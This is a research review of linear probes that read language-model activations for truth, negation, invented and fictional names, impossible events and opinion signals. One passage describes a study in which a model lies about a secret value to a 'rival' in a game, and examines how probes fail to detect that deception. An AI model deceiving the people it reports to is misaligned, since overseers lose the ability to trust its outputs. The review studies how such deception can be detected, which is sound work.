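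Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*, wrote labelled true and false statements on six topics. They trained a classifier on the model's activations for some topics and tested it on a topic they had left out. The classifier did better than asking the model directly whether a statement was true. Leaving out a topic rules out cues tied to one subject's vocabulary, but the classifier could still have relied on cues other than truth that all the topics share. The title also overstates the result, because the experiment tested whether the classifier could tell true statements from false ones, not whether the model meant to deceive anyone.

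Marks and Tegmark varied the form of the statements as well as the topic. When they plotted the activations of LLaMA-2 models, true and false statements separated visibly within each set of simple statements, but the direction of separation sometimes differed between sets. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model, but along a common direction in the 70-billion-parameter model. Marks and Tegmark took this as a sign that larger models represent truth more abstractly.

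Marks and Tegmark's probes, trained on number comparisons, reached an accuracy of 0.97 on statements about Spanish translations. Garg's classifier, trained only on the text of the same comparisons, scored 0.49, no better than chance, because the wording of number comparisons doesn't help with Spanish translations. This makes the probes' transfer results more convincing, since the model's activations must have contained something that the two kinds of statement share.

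### Why negation inverts a probe

When Herrmann and Levinstein tested early probes on negated sentences, accuracy dropped to the level of guessing, probably because the probes had learned to detect how closely words are associated rather than whether a statement is true. In affirmative statements, the two go together. "Paris" and "France" occur together in countless texts, and "Paris is in France" is true. "Paris is not in France" is false, although the words are just as closely associated.

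Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B gave it. The correlation was 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities, but −0.63 for their negated versions and −0.89 for negated statements about translations. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country.

In the worked example, suppose the first entry reflects truth and the second reflects whether the two names belong together. The true statement "Paris is not in Spain" might then have activations (1, −2), and the false statement "Paris is not in France" might have (−1, 2). The probe scores the true statement −6 and the false one 6, which is the wrong way round.

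In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed that something like this happens in real models. On their account, as Vicidomini sets it out, truth occupies two dimensions. One calculates a truth direction from affirmative statements, t_A, and another from negated ones, t_N, and combines them:

t_G ∝ t_A + t_N and t_P ∝ t_A − t_N

In the example, t_A is (2, 4) and t_N is (2, −4). Their sum, (4, 0), is the general truth direction, t_G. It gives the second entry no weight and classifies all the statements correctly. Their difference, (0, 8), is the polarity direction, t_P, along which true affirmative statements lie on one side and true negated statements on the other.

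Vicidomini measured both directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated ones. Vicidomini then mixed affirmative and negated pairs and calculated the direction in which the true and false versions differed most. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the polarity direction and only 0.157 with the general truth direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A method based on the largest difference between true and false statements can therefore find something other than truth.

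Bürger and colleagues had analysed a single layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) examined every layer of four open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind from layer 4 onward. From layer 4 to layer 10, however, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning that they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers worked well on both affirmative and negated statements.

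At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38 percent of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10 percent. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third, and in deeper layers the general direction explained more than the polarity direction. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a lasting feature of how it represents truth. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, where the direction separating true from false statements was opposite for affirmative and negated statements in early layers and shared in later ones.

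This sequence would make sense if early layers register that two names belong together and later layers combine that with the word "not". It also shows that a probe can score almost perfectly without detecting truth. Testing the layer 4 probe on more affirmative statements, however many, would not have revealed the problem.

### Harder statements and direct questions

The probes discussed so far deal with facts that a model can recall. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, hardly better than chance. One trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the activations did encode whether the count was right, but along a different direction from the one the first probe had learned. Probes for arithmetic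 also did worse on longer problems. True and false equations with one operation separated well in later layers, but probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

These failures may occur because the model judges hard statements correctly but represents the result differently, or because it cannot judge them at all. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' answers, a comparison that might have distinguished the two explanations. The harder statements were also longer, and their length may have affected the probes too.

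Putting a question before the statement also changed the results. When the prompt began "Is the following correct?", the truth direction for simple facts was almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions. The question also helped probes transfer between subjects. Probes trained on arithmetic with two operations reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on facts about cities when the prompt included the question, but transferred only weakly without it. However, the question makes the model prepare an answer, and Poulis and colleagues read the activations at the end of the prompt, just before that answer. The better transfer may therefore come from a shared representation of "yes" and "no" rather than of truth.

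Vicidomini's results suggest that a single direction works best when the statements are familiar and similar. On the 45 pairs of well-known facts, a single direction scored 0.938 and a full logistic regression scored 0.989. On a mixture of obscure facts and common misconceptions, the single direction fell to 0.638 while the full regression scored 0.841, so most of the information was still present but not along one direction. The paper's figures don't support Vicidomini's claim that, within each family of models, the gap between the two methods shrinks as factual knowledge increases. Of the two Gemma models, the one that completed fewer facts had a much smaller gap, and in the Granite family the gap grew slightly with knowledge.

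Other studies also suggest that the models they tested may represent truth with several related signals rather than one. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, computed separate directions for correct answers to science questions, school biology questions and questions about popular misconceptions. In most of their five models, these directions were close to perpendicular. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that probes for errors in a model's own answers carry over only between tasks that require similar skills.

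### Probes against the model's own answers

Burns and colleagues reported that their probe was four points more accurate than the models' own answers, which raised the possibility that models contain knowledge they do not express. That possibility is separate from whether models internally represent the difference between true and false statements. If a model answers correctly exactly when a probe does, the probe has found no unexpressed knowledge, but the model has still distinguished true from false.

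Some of the best evidence for hidden knowledge concerns numbers. *Revealing economic facts*, a 2025 paper, trained linear models to estimate economic statistics from a language model's activations. With a few dozen labelled examples, the estimates were often more accurate than the figures the language model wrote, especially for less common statistics. This held for all the language models tested, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters. The linear models could beat the written answers even when they were trained only on other statistics, so the labels did not supply all the knowledge.

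Armstrong and colleagues report much larger gains on multiple-choice tests. Using fifty questions, they subtracted the average activations for wrong answers from the average for right ones. For each new question, they chose the answer whose activations lay furthest along the resulting direction. On TruthfulQA, the set of questions about misconceptions, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 28.7 to 80.4 percent.

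The size of that gain depends on how one measures the model's own answer. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes two common methods. In cloze scoring, the model assigns a probability to each option without the others in the prompt. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists all the options and the model picks a letter. Armstrong and colleagues compared their direction with a form of cloze scoring, which can give a correct answer a low score because it is oddly worded. A model that does badly on it might still pick the right answer from a list.

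Most of the improvement on TruthfulQA also required examples from TruthfulQA. In the three smallest models, a direction learned from science questions added 5 to 13 percentage points, while one learned from TruthfulQA added 38 to 45. Fifty examples may be enough to learn what right answers on that test look like. Training a text-only classifier like Garg's on the same fifty examples would show how much of the gain this explains.

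The advantage disappeared when the model wrote its own answers. Armstrong and colleagues had the model generate five answers to each trivia question and used the direction to choose one. The chosen answers were right 35.3 percent of the time, compared with 36.0 percent for the model's default answers. Choosing a correct answer whenever the five included one would have raised this to 46.7 percent. They attribute the result to a mismatch between the short answers used to find the direction and the longer ones the model wrote.

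A faulty measurement of the model's answer can also make a probe look better than it is. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examined a software library that estimates a model's confidence from the probability it gives to the word "True". The library reads that probability at a position where the model is about to write something else. On a general-knowledge test, three Qwen3 models typically gave "True" and "False" a combined probability of less than one in a billion at that position. The confidence scores were no better than chance on that test and worse than chance on trivia questions, so almost any probe would beat them.

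When a model's output or the question already predicts well whether the model's answer is correct, adding activations usually improves the prediction only a little. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to output-based signals raised the AUROC for predicting wrong answers to multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. The gains were below 0.005 on a task about whether certain identifiers existed, partly because the baseline was already close to perfect. All four gains were statistically distinguishable from zero. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations predicted correct answers at most 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt did, a difference within the noise.

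Even a successful prediction of this kind may depend little on the model's own knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues used a model's activations on a question to predict whether it would answer correctly. On standard tests, other models' activations worked just as well. The researchers suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right. If so, the probe may mainly detect that a question is easy.

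Probes are also limited when the model is simply mistaken. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true. False answers that drew on the model's associations with the subject produced activations that largely overlapped with those of correct answers, while false answers without such associations were easy to detect. Overall, probes recover somewhat more than models express in their written answers, but the large gaps shrink under fairer comparisons.

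### Truth, plausibility, common opinion or the expected answer

To find out whether a probe detects truth or a property that usually accompanies it, such as plausibility, an experimenter needs statements in which the two differ. Negated statements provide some, because the false ones are often more probable text than the true ones. Marks and Tegmark added a set of nonfactual texts that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. If a probe trained only to distinguish these two kinds of ending also separated true statements from false ones, plausibility could explain the results.

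Von Klinski and colleagues made false answers more likely than true ones by showing Llama 3.3 70B a series of wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded them. A probe trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities and translations still ranked the true answers higher, with an AUROC of 0.982. This is good evidence that the probe was not just measuring how likely the text was.

Common opinion is harder to separate from truth, because researchers choose statements on which everyone agrees. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) partly tests this with false claims that people in a past era believed. The direction of a probe that separated these claims from other falsehoods was nearly perpendicular to that of the truth probe, so past belief and truth seem to have separate signals. But present-day opinion is the more important alternative explanation for what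 a truth probe detects, and testing it requires misconceptions that are still popular and that the model can recognise as false.

A probe might also be detecting the answer that the instructions call for, rather than the truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a game in which the prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either, and more data of the same kind would not show which. With a rival, they are always opposite, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for truth must have an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer.

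In one model that had learned to deceive the rival every time, a probe trained on ally conversations scored 0.006 for truth. A probe trained on both ally and rival conversations scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score did not show that the model had stopped representing the true value. The prompt had stated that value, so the second probe may have been detecting a stored copy of it rather than a judgement. The example still shows that experimenters who want to measure truth should train probes on cases where the expected answer is false.

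Von Klinski and colleagues found the same confusion in ordinary truth probes. They asked questions such as "What is 7+6?" and required the answer in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets with an incorrect answer in the right ones. The probe had scored 0.982 on the likelihood test but scored 0.070 here, which means it nearly always ranked the incorrect answer higher. It also scored only 0.621 when the false answer matched the private belief of a character the model was playing.

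When the researchers added training questions with instructions to answer falsely, the resulting probe scored 1.000 on all three tests. This result is less impressive because they had chosen the training data to remove these specific confusions, and they expect that others remain.

Reading the model's activations on a bare statement avoids part of this problem, since there is no question to answer or instruction to obey. Marks and Tegmark's main probes worked this way, as did the probes that Poulis and colleagues saw go from inverting negations to classifying them correctly. Plausibility and wording do not easily explain those results. The results are good evidence that, for simple, well-known facts, the middle layers of these models distinguish true statements from false ones. However, the score of 0.070 shows that a probe built on such statements can still fail once the model has instructions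 to follow.

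## Probes for fictional, invented and impossible content

A truth probe with only two possible answers must classify "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago" as true or false, although neither place exists in the world or in any known work of fiction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) use this example in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* to argue that probes need a third answer for claims about which a model has learned nothing either way.

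The probe in the earlier two-dimensional example measures position along only one direction, so it can miss a third group of statements. It adds twice a statement's first entry to four times its second, which gives the true statements an average score of 10. If statements about invented cities clustered around (−3, 4), they would lie well away from both the true and the false statements, but their average score would also be −6 + 16 = 10. A score near the boundary is also ambiguous, because it may mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe reads the model badly.

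Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad let a two-way probe abstain by using conformal prediction, which sets aside some labelled statements to find the range of scores typical of each class. They set the ranges so that a statement's score would fall within the range for its correct class about 90 percent of the time. A statement counted as "neither" if its score fitted both classes or none. In Llama-3-8B, most statements about invented cities still had scores typical of true or false statements.

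### A probe with three answers

Their method sorts statements into true, false and neither. They define a claim as true for a model if what the model has learned supports the claim strongly enough, and as false if it supports the negation strongly enough. A claim is "neither" if the model has too little support for both the claim and its negation, so the label means something close to "unknown".

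The method reads every token of a statement, not only the last. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing is true or false until the word "Latvia", so the method assumes that only a few tokens carry the signal and that they lie in the part that completes the claim. A first linear classifier finds the highest-scoring tokens in that part, and a second learns to separate them from all other tokens. The researchers do this once each for "true", "false" and "neither", then convert the three scores into probabilities:

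p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(true)) + exp(z(false)) + exp(z(neither))]

Here z(k) is the rescaled score from the probe for class k. Scores of 0.2 for true, −0.5 for false and 2 for neither would give probabilities of 13, 7 and 80 percent.

They tested the method on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about where cities are, what medicines treat and what words mean. Their measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is 1 if a method sorts every statement correctly and 0 if it does no better than chance.

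| Method | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way probe (average over models) | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Two-way probe that can abstain (range over models) | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.48 to 0.60 | 0.36 to 0.42 |
| Asking the model (range over models) | 0.00 to 0.82 | 0.02 to 0.52 | −0.06 to 0.35 |

The comparison gives the three-way probe an advantage, because it was trained on statements about invented things and the two-way probe was not. A simpler three-way classifier that used only the last token did about as well on that token as the full method, so most of the improvement over the two-way probe seems to come from adding the third class.

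Reading every token helps when the experimenter does not know where a claim ends, as in ordinary prose. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used the two-way probe's highest score anywhere in the sentence, the probe's result for cities fell to between 0 and 0.31, because it gave confident scores to words such as "the" and "city" that came before any claim. The full three-way method did as well as before.

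The probes also transferred unevenly between subjects. One trained on word definitions scored 0.90 on cities and 0.72 on medicines, while one trained on cities scored only 0.62 on medicines and 0.63 on words. These scores combine mistakes among all three classes, so they don't show how well the "neither" signal transfers by itself.

To test whether the models use these directions, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad pushed activations along the "true" direction just before the end of a statement. In 41 of 48 combinations of model and subject, the stronger push changed the probability of the correct ending differently from that of a random ending. The "neither" signal meets Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion fairly well, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did not push along that direction, so their experiment does not show that it meets the criterion of use.

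### Making names that a model has not seen

The result depends on how the researchers invented the names. They broke existing names into overlapping groups of two or three letters, counted how often each group followed another, and used the counts to generate new names with similar spelling. This produced 500 city names. Removing those in a geographical database left 310, and then removing those for which a web search found a city with nearly the same name left 219. The same checks reduced 250 country names to 138.

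The 876 affirmative statements used 219 city names, so each name appeared in four statements on average. The researchers kept each pairing of city and country in either the training or the test set, but the same invented city could still appear in both sets with different countries. A probe could then do somewhat better by learning particular names. This can't explain the transfer from words to cities, because the word and city statements share no such names.

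A web search also cannot show what text a model was trained on. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, avoided this problem by using Pythia models, whose training text, the Pile, is searchable. They took facts about people, companies and products from Wikipedia and had another language model replace each subject's name with a similar invented one. For example, the Australian cyclist Allan Peiper's name was replaced with an invented name that sounded Australian.

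They then checked how often 1,000 names for each of eight types of fact, half real and half invented, occurred in the Pile's training portion. Depending on the type of fact, the median real name occurred 112 to 1,989 times and the median invented name zero to two times.

Srinivas and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell real names from invented ones, using the activations at the last token of each name. Its AUROC was above 0.9 in Pythia models with more than 2 billion parameters. It was lower in smaller models, but even the activations of the smallest, with 70 million parameters, carried some information about whether a name was real. The regression worked best on layers just before the middle of the network. The models nonetheless went on to make specific claims about the invented names.

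The classifier did worst on people and their places of birth and death. Invented names of this kind also appeared in the Pile more often than any others, presumably because a plausible personal name often belongs to a real person. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that these accidental matches caused the classifier's errors. If so, it was detecting whether the name had occurred in training rather than whether the particular person existed.

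### Fictional or merely unfamiliar

This is the main alternative explanation for all results with invented names. A model may have no signal for things that do not exist, only one for names it has rarely or never seen. Familiarity and existence can vary independently:

| | Common in training text | Rare or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Exists | Paris | A small village, an obscure drug |
| Does not exist | Hogwarts, Bikini Bottom | Staakess, Soldovadago |

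The two studies mainly compare familiar things that exist with unfamiliar things that do not. A probe for existence and a probe for familiarity would both do well on this comparison. They would give different results for the small village and for Hogwarts, which the existence probe would group with Staakess and the familiarity probe with Paris.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's statements include some obscure real names. Half of their 1,400 cities are a random sample of places with at least 30,000 inhabitants, and their medicines include names like PR-104. The three-way probe did worse on medicines than on cities. The models may represent obscure drugs much like invented ones, as the familiarity explanation predicts, or they may lack information about what many drugs treat. An overall score cannot separate these two kinds of error.

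Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad set out to find a signal for missing knowledge, and Srinivas and colleagues describe their signal as showing whether an entity is within the model's knowledge. Neither aim depends on detecting fiction. A signal for missing knowledge could not also serve as a signal for fiction, because the people in a local newspaper report and the characters in an unpublished novel are equally unfamiliar to a model, while Sherlock Holmes is more familiar than most people who ever lived in London.

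Spelling could also confound these probes, because invented names may share features that a classifier could pick up without a language model, such as unusual letter combinations or surnames that another model often generates. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reduce this risk by generating names from the letter patterns of real ones. Running a text-only classifier like Garg's on the names would measure how much of the risk remains in either study.

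### Known fiction against invented statements

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between familiar and unfamiliar things that do not exist. It adds statements from known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", to the true, false and invented statements from an earlier version of the *Trilemma* study. The fictional cities came from lists on Wikipedia, the medicines from fan encyclopedias and a spoof guide to diseases, and the words from Roald Dahl's books and from Dothraki and Na'vi, two languages created for the screen.

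Dies and colleagues also generated a second set of invented names from the letter patterns of the fictional names. If known fiction and invented statements still had different effects, spelling would be less likely to explain the difference. They measured the probability that each model gave to the main terms in a statement to check that the known fiction was more familiar than the invented statements. On average, terms in true statements ranked highest, followed by those in false statements, known fiction and invented statements.

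The experiment measured how much unreal statements affect a model's judgement of real ones. The researchers put 100 statements of one kind in the prompt, followed by a true statement about the same subject, such as the location of a real city. They then asked the model whether the last statement was true, false or neither. The retraction rate is the share of true statements that a model called true without the 100 statements but not with them. The table gives the medians for 21 models with about 3 to 72 billion parameters.

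| Statements in the prompt | Cities | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, spelled like real names | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Invented, spelled like fictional names | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Known fiction | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Known fiction, only statements true in the story | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Invented statements made models withdraw about half or more of the true answers they had given, while known fiction had a much smaller effect. This pattern was weaker for medicines. The pattern was similar whether the prompt contained 20 or 50 statements, and also when the baseline prompt contained true statements, so the extra text alone does not explain it.

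Models therefore respond differently to the two kinds of unreal statement, so a researcher should not substitute one for the other. Dies and colleagues favour familiarity as the explanation. A model might also recognise the known fiction as fiction and ignore it when judging real cities, which would produce the same numbers.

The two sets also differ in a simpler way, because known fiction often links a made-up name to something real, such as Bikini Bottom to the Pacific Ocean or "snozzberry" to "berry". The invented statements link two meaningless names, as in "Tsngawnol is a hapxay". A hundred such statements may lead a model to treat the exercise as being about nonsense and "neither" as the expected answer. The medical examples fit this explanation. Known fiction there can also link two made-up terms, as in a "Trump Virus" that treats "Xenovirus Takis-B", and the gap was smaller. Testing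 statements that link invented cities to real countries would show how much this difference matters.

Dies and colleagues ran a second version of the experiment on activations. They relabelled one kind of unreal statement as true, retrained the three-way probe, and counted the true statements that it no longer classified as true. The median rate was below 2 percent for cities, 4 percent for medicines and 8 percent for words. Relabelling invented statements often changed the classification of at least as many true statements as relabelling known fiction, but the order varied between topics and the differences were tiny.

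Low rates are unsurprising here, because with so many dimensions a linear classifier can usually include another group while still including the first. They do not show that the models distinguish fiction from fact. The original probe separated true statements from a mixture of false, fictional and invented ones, and the researchers did not train a probe to separate fiction from the rest.

A successor study, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, replaced the before-and-after comparison with a score for each belief. It measures how often a belief P survives when the model considers it together with another statement x:

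γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

The statements x are all the other statements that the three-way probe classifies as true or neither, and t is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements it classifies as true. The researchers estimated Pr(P | x) by probing the activations for a sentence of the form "Given x, P". If the probability for "Oslo is in Norway" stayed above t when conditioned on 150 of 200 other statements, its stability would be 0.75.

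Across 12 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, typical stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. The researchers then compared beliefs that the probe rated about equally probable, challenging the model on each three times in conversation. Confidence in the less stable belief changed more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11. This study left out the known fiction and used only true, false and invented statements, so it refines the measure of stability but adds no evidence on whether familiarity or fictional status explains the earlier result.

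### Possible, impossible and inconceivable events

Lepori and colleagues used ordinary words to describe events that were probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable, so unfamiliar names cannot explain their results. For example, they class baking a cake inside a freezer as impossible and baking one inside a sigh as inconceivable. The sentences come from a dataset whose creators estimated that the four kinds occur about equally often in natural text, so frequency alone should not distinguish them.

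For n matched pairs of sentences, the direction that separates two categories is

v = (1/n) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

Here h(x) denotes the model's activations on sentence x at a layer chosen by cross-validation. Lepori and colleagues call v a modal difference vector because philosophers use "modal" to describe questions of possibility and necessity.

The important test was on three other datasets, in which events are impossible or inconceivable for different reasons than in the original data. One of them had biologically impossible events, such as a person about to be born with two wings, instead of events that broke physical laws. The new inconceivable events had objects acting like people, as in "The laptop bought the teacher", while the original ones involved abstract things in the wrong place.

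Some of the new pairs were designed to prevent probes from relying on shortcuts. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" contain the same words, so a probe that only recognised particular words could not tell them apart. In other pairs, the inconceivable sentence had the more closely related words. For example, research funded by a microscope makes no sense, while research funded by a traveller is merely odd, but "microscope" is more closely related to "research". On these pairs, the probabilities that models assigned to the sentences were systematically misleading. The modal difference vectors sorted both kinds of pair reliably in models with at least 2 billion parameters.

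Below that size the results were mixed. In these smaller models, the sentence's probability distinguished probable events from inconceivable ones better than the vector did. The study included only six models below 2 billion parameters and five above, and four of the six were versions of GPT-2, which is much older than the rest. The gap may therefore reflect differences in training as well as size.

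Lepori and colleagues found that the distinctions appeared in a consistent order, whether they compared smaller models with larger ones, earlier layers with later ones, or earlier training checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B with later ones. Models first separated inconceivable events from all others, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable ones, and finally improbable from impossible ones. Children also have trouble with the last distinction and often judge improbable events to be impossible.

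The vectors also matched human judgements. The researchers scored each sentence with three of the vectors, then trained a logistic regression on these scores to predict how many people would choose each category. Each prediction was for a sentence left out of the training data. The table compares the results for Gemma-2-9B with those of a regression that used only the sentence's probability.

| "Someone is about to …" | People answering "possible" | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
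|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The vectors were also better than the alternatives at predicting which sentences people would disagree about. They must therefore encode more than a crude distinction between sense and nonsense, since "staying awake for five days" and "staying awake for five years" differ by one ordinary word.

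It is less certain what each vector measures. The vector separating probable from improbable events correlated strongly with people's ratings of how likely an event was. For the vector separating impossible from inconceivable events, the main correlation was with how easily people could picture the sentence. Lepori and colleagues suggest that people may also use imagination to make this distinction. But the inconceivable sentences used to find that vector contained abstract nouns such as "sigh", which are hard to picture in any sentence. None of the three new datasets paired impossible with inconceivable events, so the researchers could not test this vector on new material.

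A preliminary steering experiment added the vectors to the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B while the models completed 30 sentences. Gemma normally ended "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon" or "bottle of milk". Steering toward the impossible produced "song" and "video game", and steering toward the inconceivable produced "smile". The unsteered models assigned lower probability to the improbable endings than to the normal ones, lower still to the impossible endings, and the lowest to the inconceivable endings.

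This suggests that the vectors affect what the models write, but the effect was unreliable. When steered toward the inconceivable, Llama still wrote about hitting a ball with a bat, and some endings were fragments of web code. The steered models were compared with unsteered models, not with models steered equally strongly in a random direction. Strong steering in any direction may make text more surprising, although it would not obviously produce the same order.

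Lepori and colleagues conclude that models represent the difference between real life and fantasy, and their evidence supports this if fantasy means events that could not happen. But much fiction contains no such events. Nothing in "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" breaks a law of nature, so there is no reason to expect a modal difference vector to separate it from a sentence about a real person who lived there. A physics textbook, though nonfiction, may describe an impossible machine to explain why it cannot work.

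### The missing comparison

None of these five studies trained a probe to separate real from well-known fictional content in running text, and no published study appears to have done so with content that is equally familiar to the model. The evidence on activations covers names the models have never seen and events that cannot happen. When asked, one model separated names such as Hogwarts from real ones almost perfectly, which familiarity alone cannot explain. This is some evidence on known fiction, but it comes from the model's answers rather than a probe, and a model may work out that something is fictional only when asked.

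The missing experiment could be run with existing tools. A researcher could search a public training collection such as the Pile for fictional and real people whose names occur equally often, and collect passages about them from realistic novels and biographies. The probe would have to work on books and characters absent from its training set. A text-only classifier would measure how well dialogue, tense and vocabulary distinguish the novels from the biographies. Adding obscure real people and obscure fictional characters would then show whether the probe detects fiction or familiarity. A probe for fiction should group the obscure characters with Sherlock Holmes, while a probe for familiarity should group them with the obscure real people.

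## Evidence on opinion and text type

There is much less evidence that models represent opinion than that they represent truth, partly because researchers lack agreed labels for opinion. They also use the word "opinion" for three different things.

An evaluative sentence, such as "the film was terrible", expresses a judgement that evidence cannot settle. An attributed belief, such as "Alice thinks the film was terrible", reports what someone believes and can be true whatever the film was like. An opinion document, such as an editorial, is a text that readers expect to contain the author's views, although many of its sentences may be statements of fact. A probe that detects one of these may not detect the others. For example, "Alice thinks the key is in the drawer" attributes a belief but evaluates nothing, and a news report can quote a politician's harsh judgement without being an editorial.

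### Disagreements over the labels

In 2018 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,035 people to sort ten statements into fact and opinion. Pew counted a statement as factual if objective evidence could prove or disprove it, even if it was false. For each statement, a majority agreed with Pew's classification, but only 26 percent recognised all the factual statements and 35 percent recognised all the opinions.

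In *Measuring vagueness and subjectivity in texts*, Icard, Claveau and colleagues (2023) ran the same ten statements through VAGO, a program that looks for words from a list of vague terms. VAGO classifies a sentence as opinion if it contains at least one subjective term, such as "excellent". Its labels differed from Pew's on three of the ten, all of which Pew considered factual. Two contained superlatives, such as the claim that American health care costs per person are "the highest in the developed world". Icard and colleagues accept that these two are factual and that VAGO's rules are too crude. The third was that the Islamic State had lost "a significant portion" of its territory in 2017. What counts as significant is a matter of judgement, and 30 percent of Pew's participants also called this statement an opinion.

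Trained annotators also have trouble telling subjective sentences from objective ones. In the CheckThat! competition, teams build systems to classify sentences from news articles as subjective or objective. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and colleagues (2025) came first in Arabic but concluded in *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* that many of the Arabic labels were wrong. For example, annotators had labelled an emotive sentence about "the heroes of Jenin camp" and "the enemy" as objective, and an announcement of a live World Cup broadcast as subjective. In the team's early experiments, no system reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) of 0.55. After a native speaker on the team relabelled a small part of the data, the score rose to 0.65. A similar method had scored 0.84 on the 2023 Arabic data.

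Even when annotators are consistent, their labels depend on the definition they follow. The CheckThat! guidelines classify a sentence that only reports someone's words as objective, however opinionated those words are, because the task concerns the views of the article's author. They classify speculation as subjective, even when evidence will eventually settle it, as with a prediction about next month's election. A probe trained on these labels would therefore learn a different distinction from one trained on Pew's labels.

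### Evaluation and certainty

Sentiment is the best-established internal signal for evaluative language. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that, in a range of models, one direction captures most of the difference between positive and negative text. Intervening on that direction changed the models' behaviour, both in artificial tasks and on a standard collection of sentences from film reviews. But sentiment does not distinguish opinion from fact. "The treatment failed" is negative and factual, while "Abortion should be legal in most cases", one of Pew's opinions, is neither praise nor criticism.

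Speakers use hedges, such as "probably" and "I think", to signal limited commitment to a statement. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists hedges among the clues to subjective language. They are unreliable, because "the train probably leaves at nine" hedges a factual claim and "democracy is the greatest form of government" is an opinion without a hedge.

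Researchers have nonetheless found directions related to uncertainty. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) treats the uncertainty a model expresses in words as one such direction. In *U-Space* (2026), adding a direction for ambiguity during a model's reasoning lowered its confidence in the part of the reasoning where the researchers applied it. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) gives the example of a question about when the current Dalai Lama was born. The model normally treated the question as unambiguous. With an ambiguity vector added, it wrote that the question was slightly ambiguous because different people had held the title, even though the question specified the current one.

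These experiments suggest that models have internal signals for their own uncertainty and that these signals influence what they write. The experiments did not test whether models can recognise when an author is hedging, which is a different ability. Researchers also cannot read a model's certainty from its wording. Hedges often fail to match the model's underlying certainty, according to work cited in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), and *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that people differ widely in how much doubt they read into the same phrase.

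### Beliefs attributed to a character

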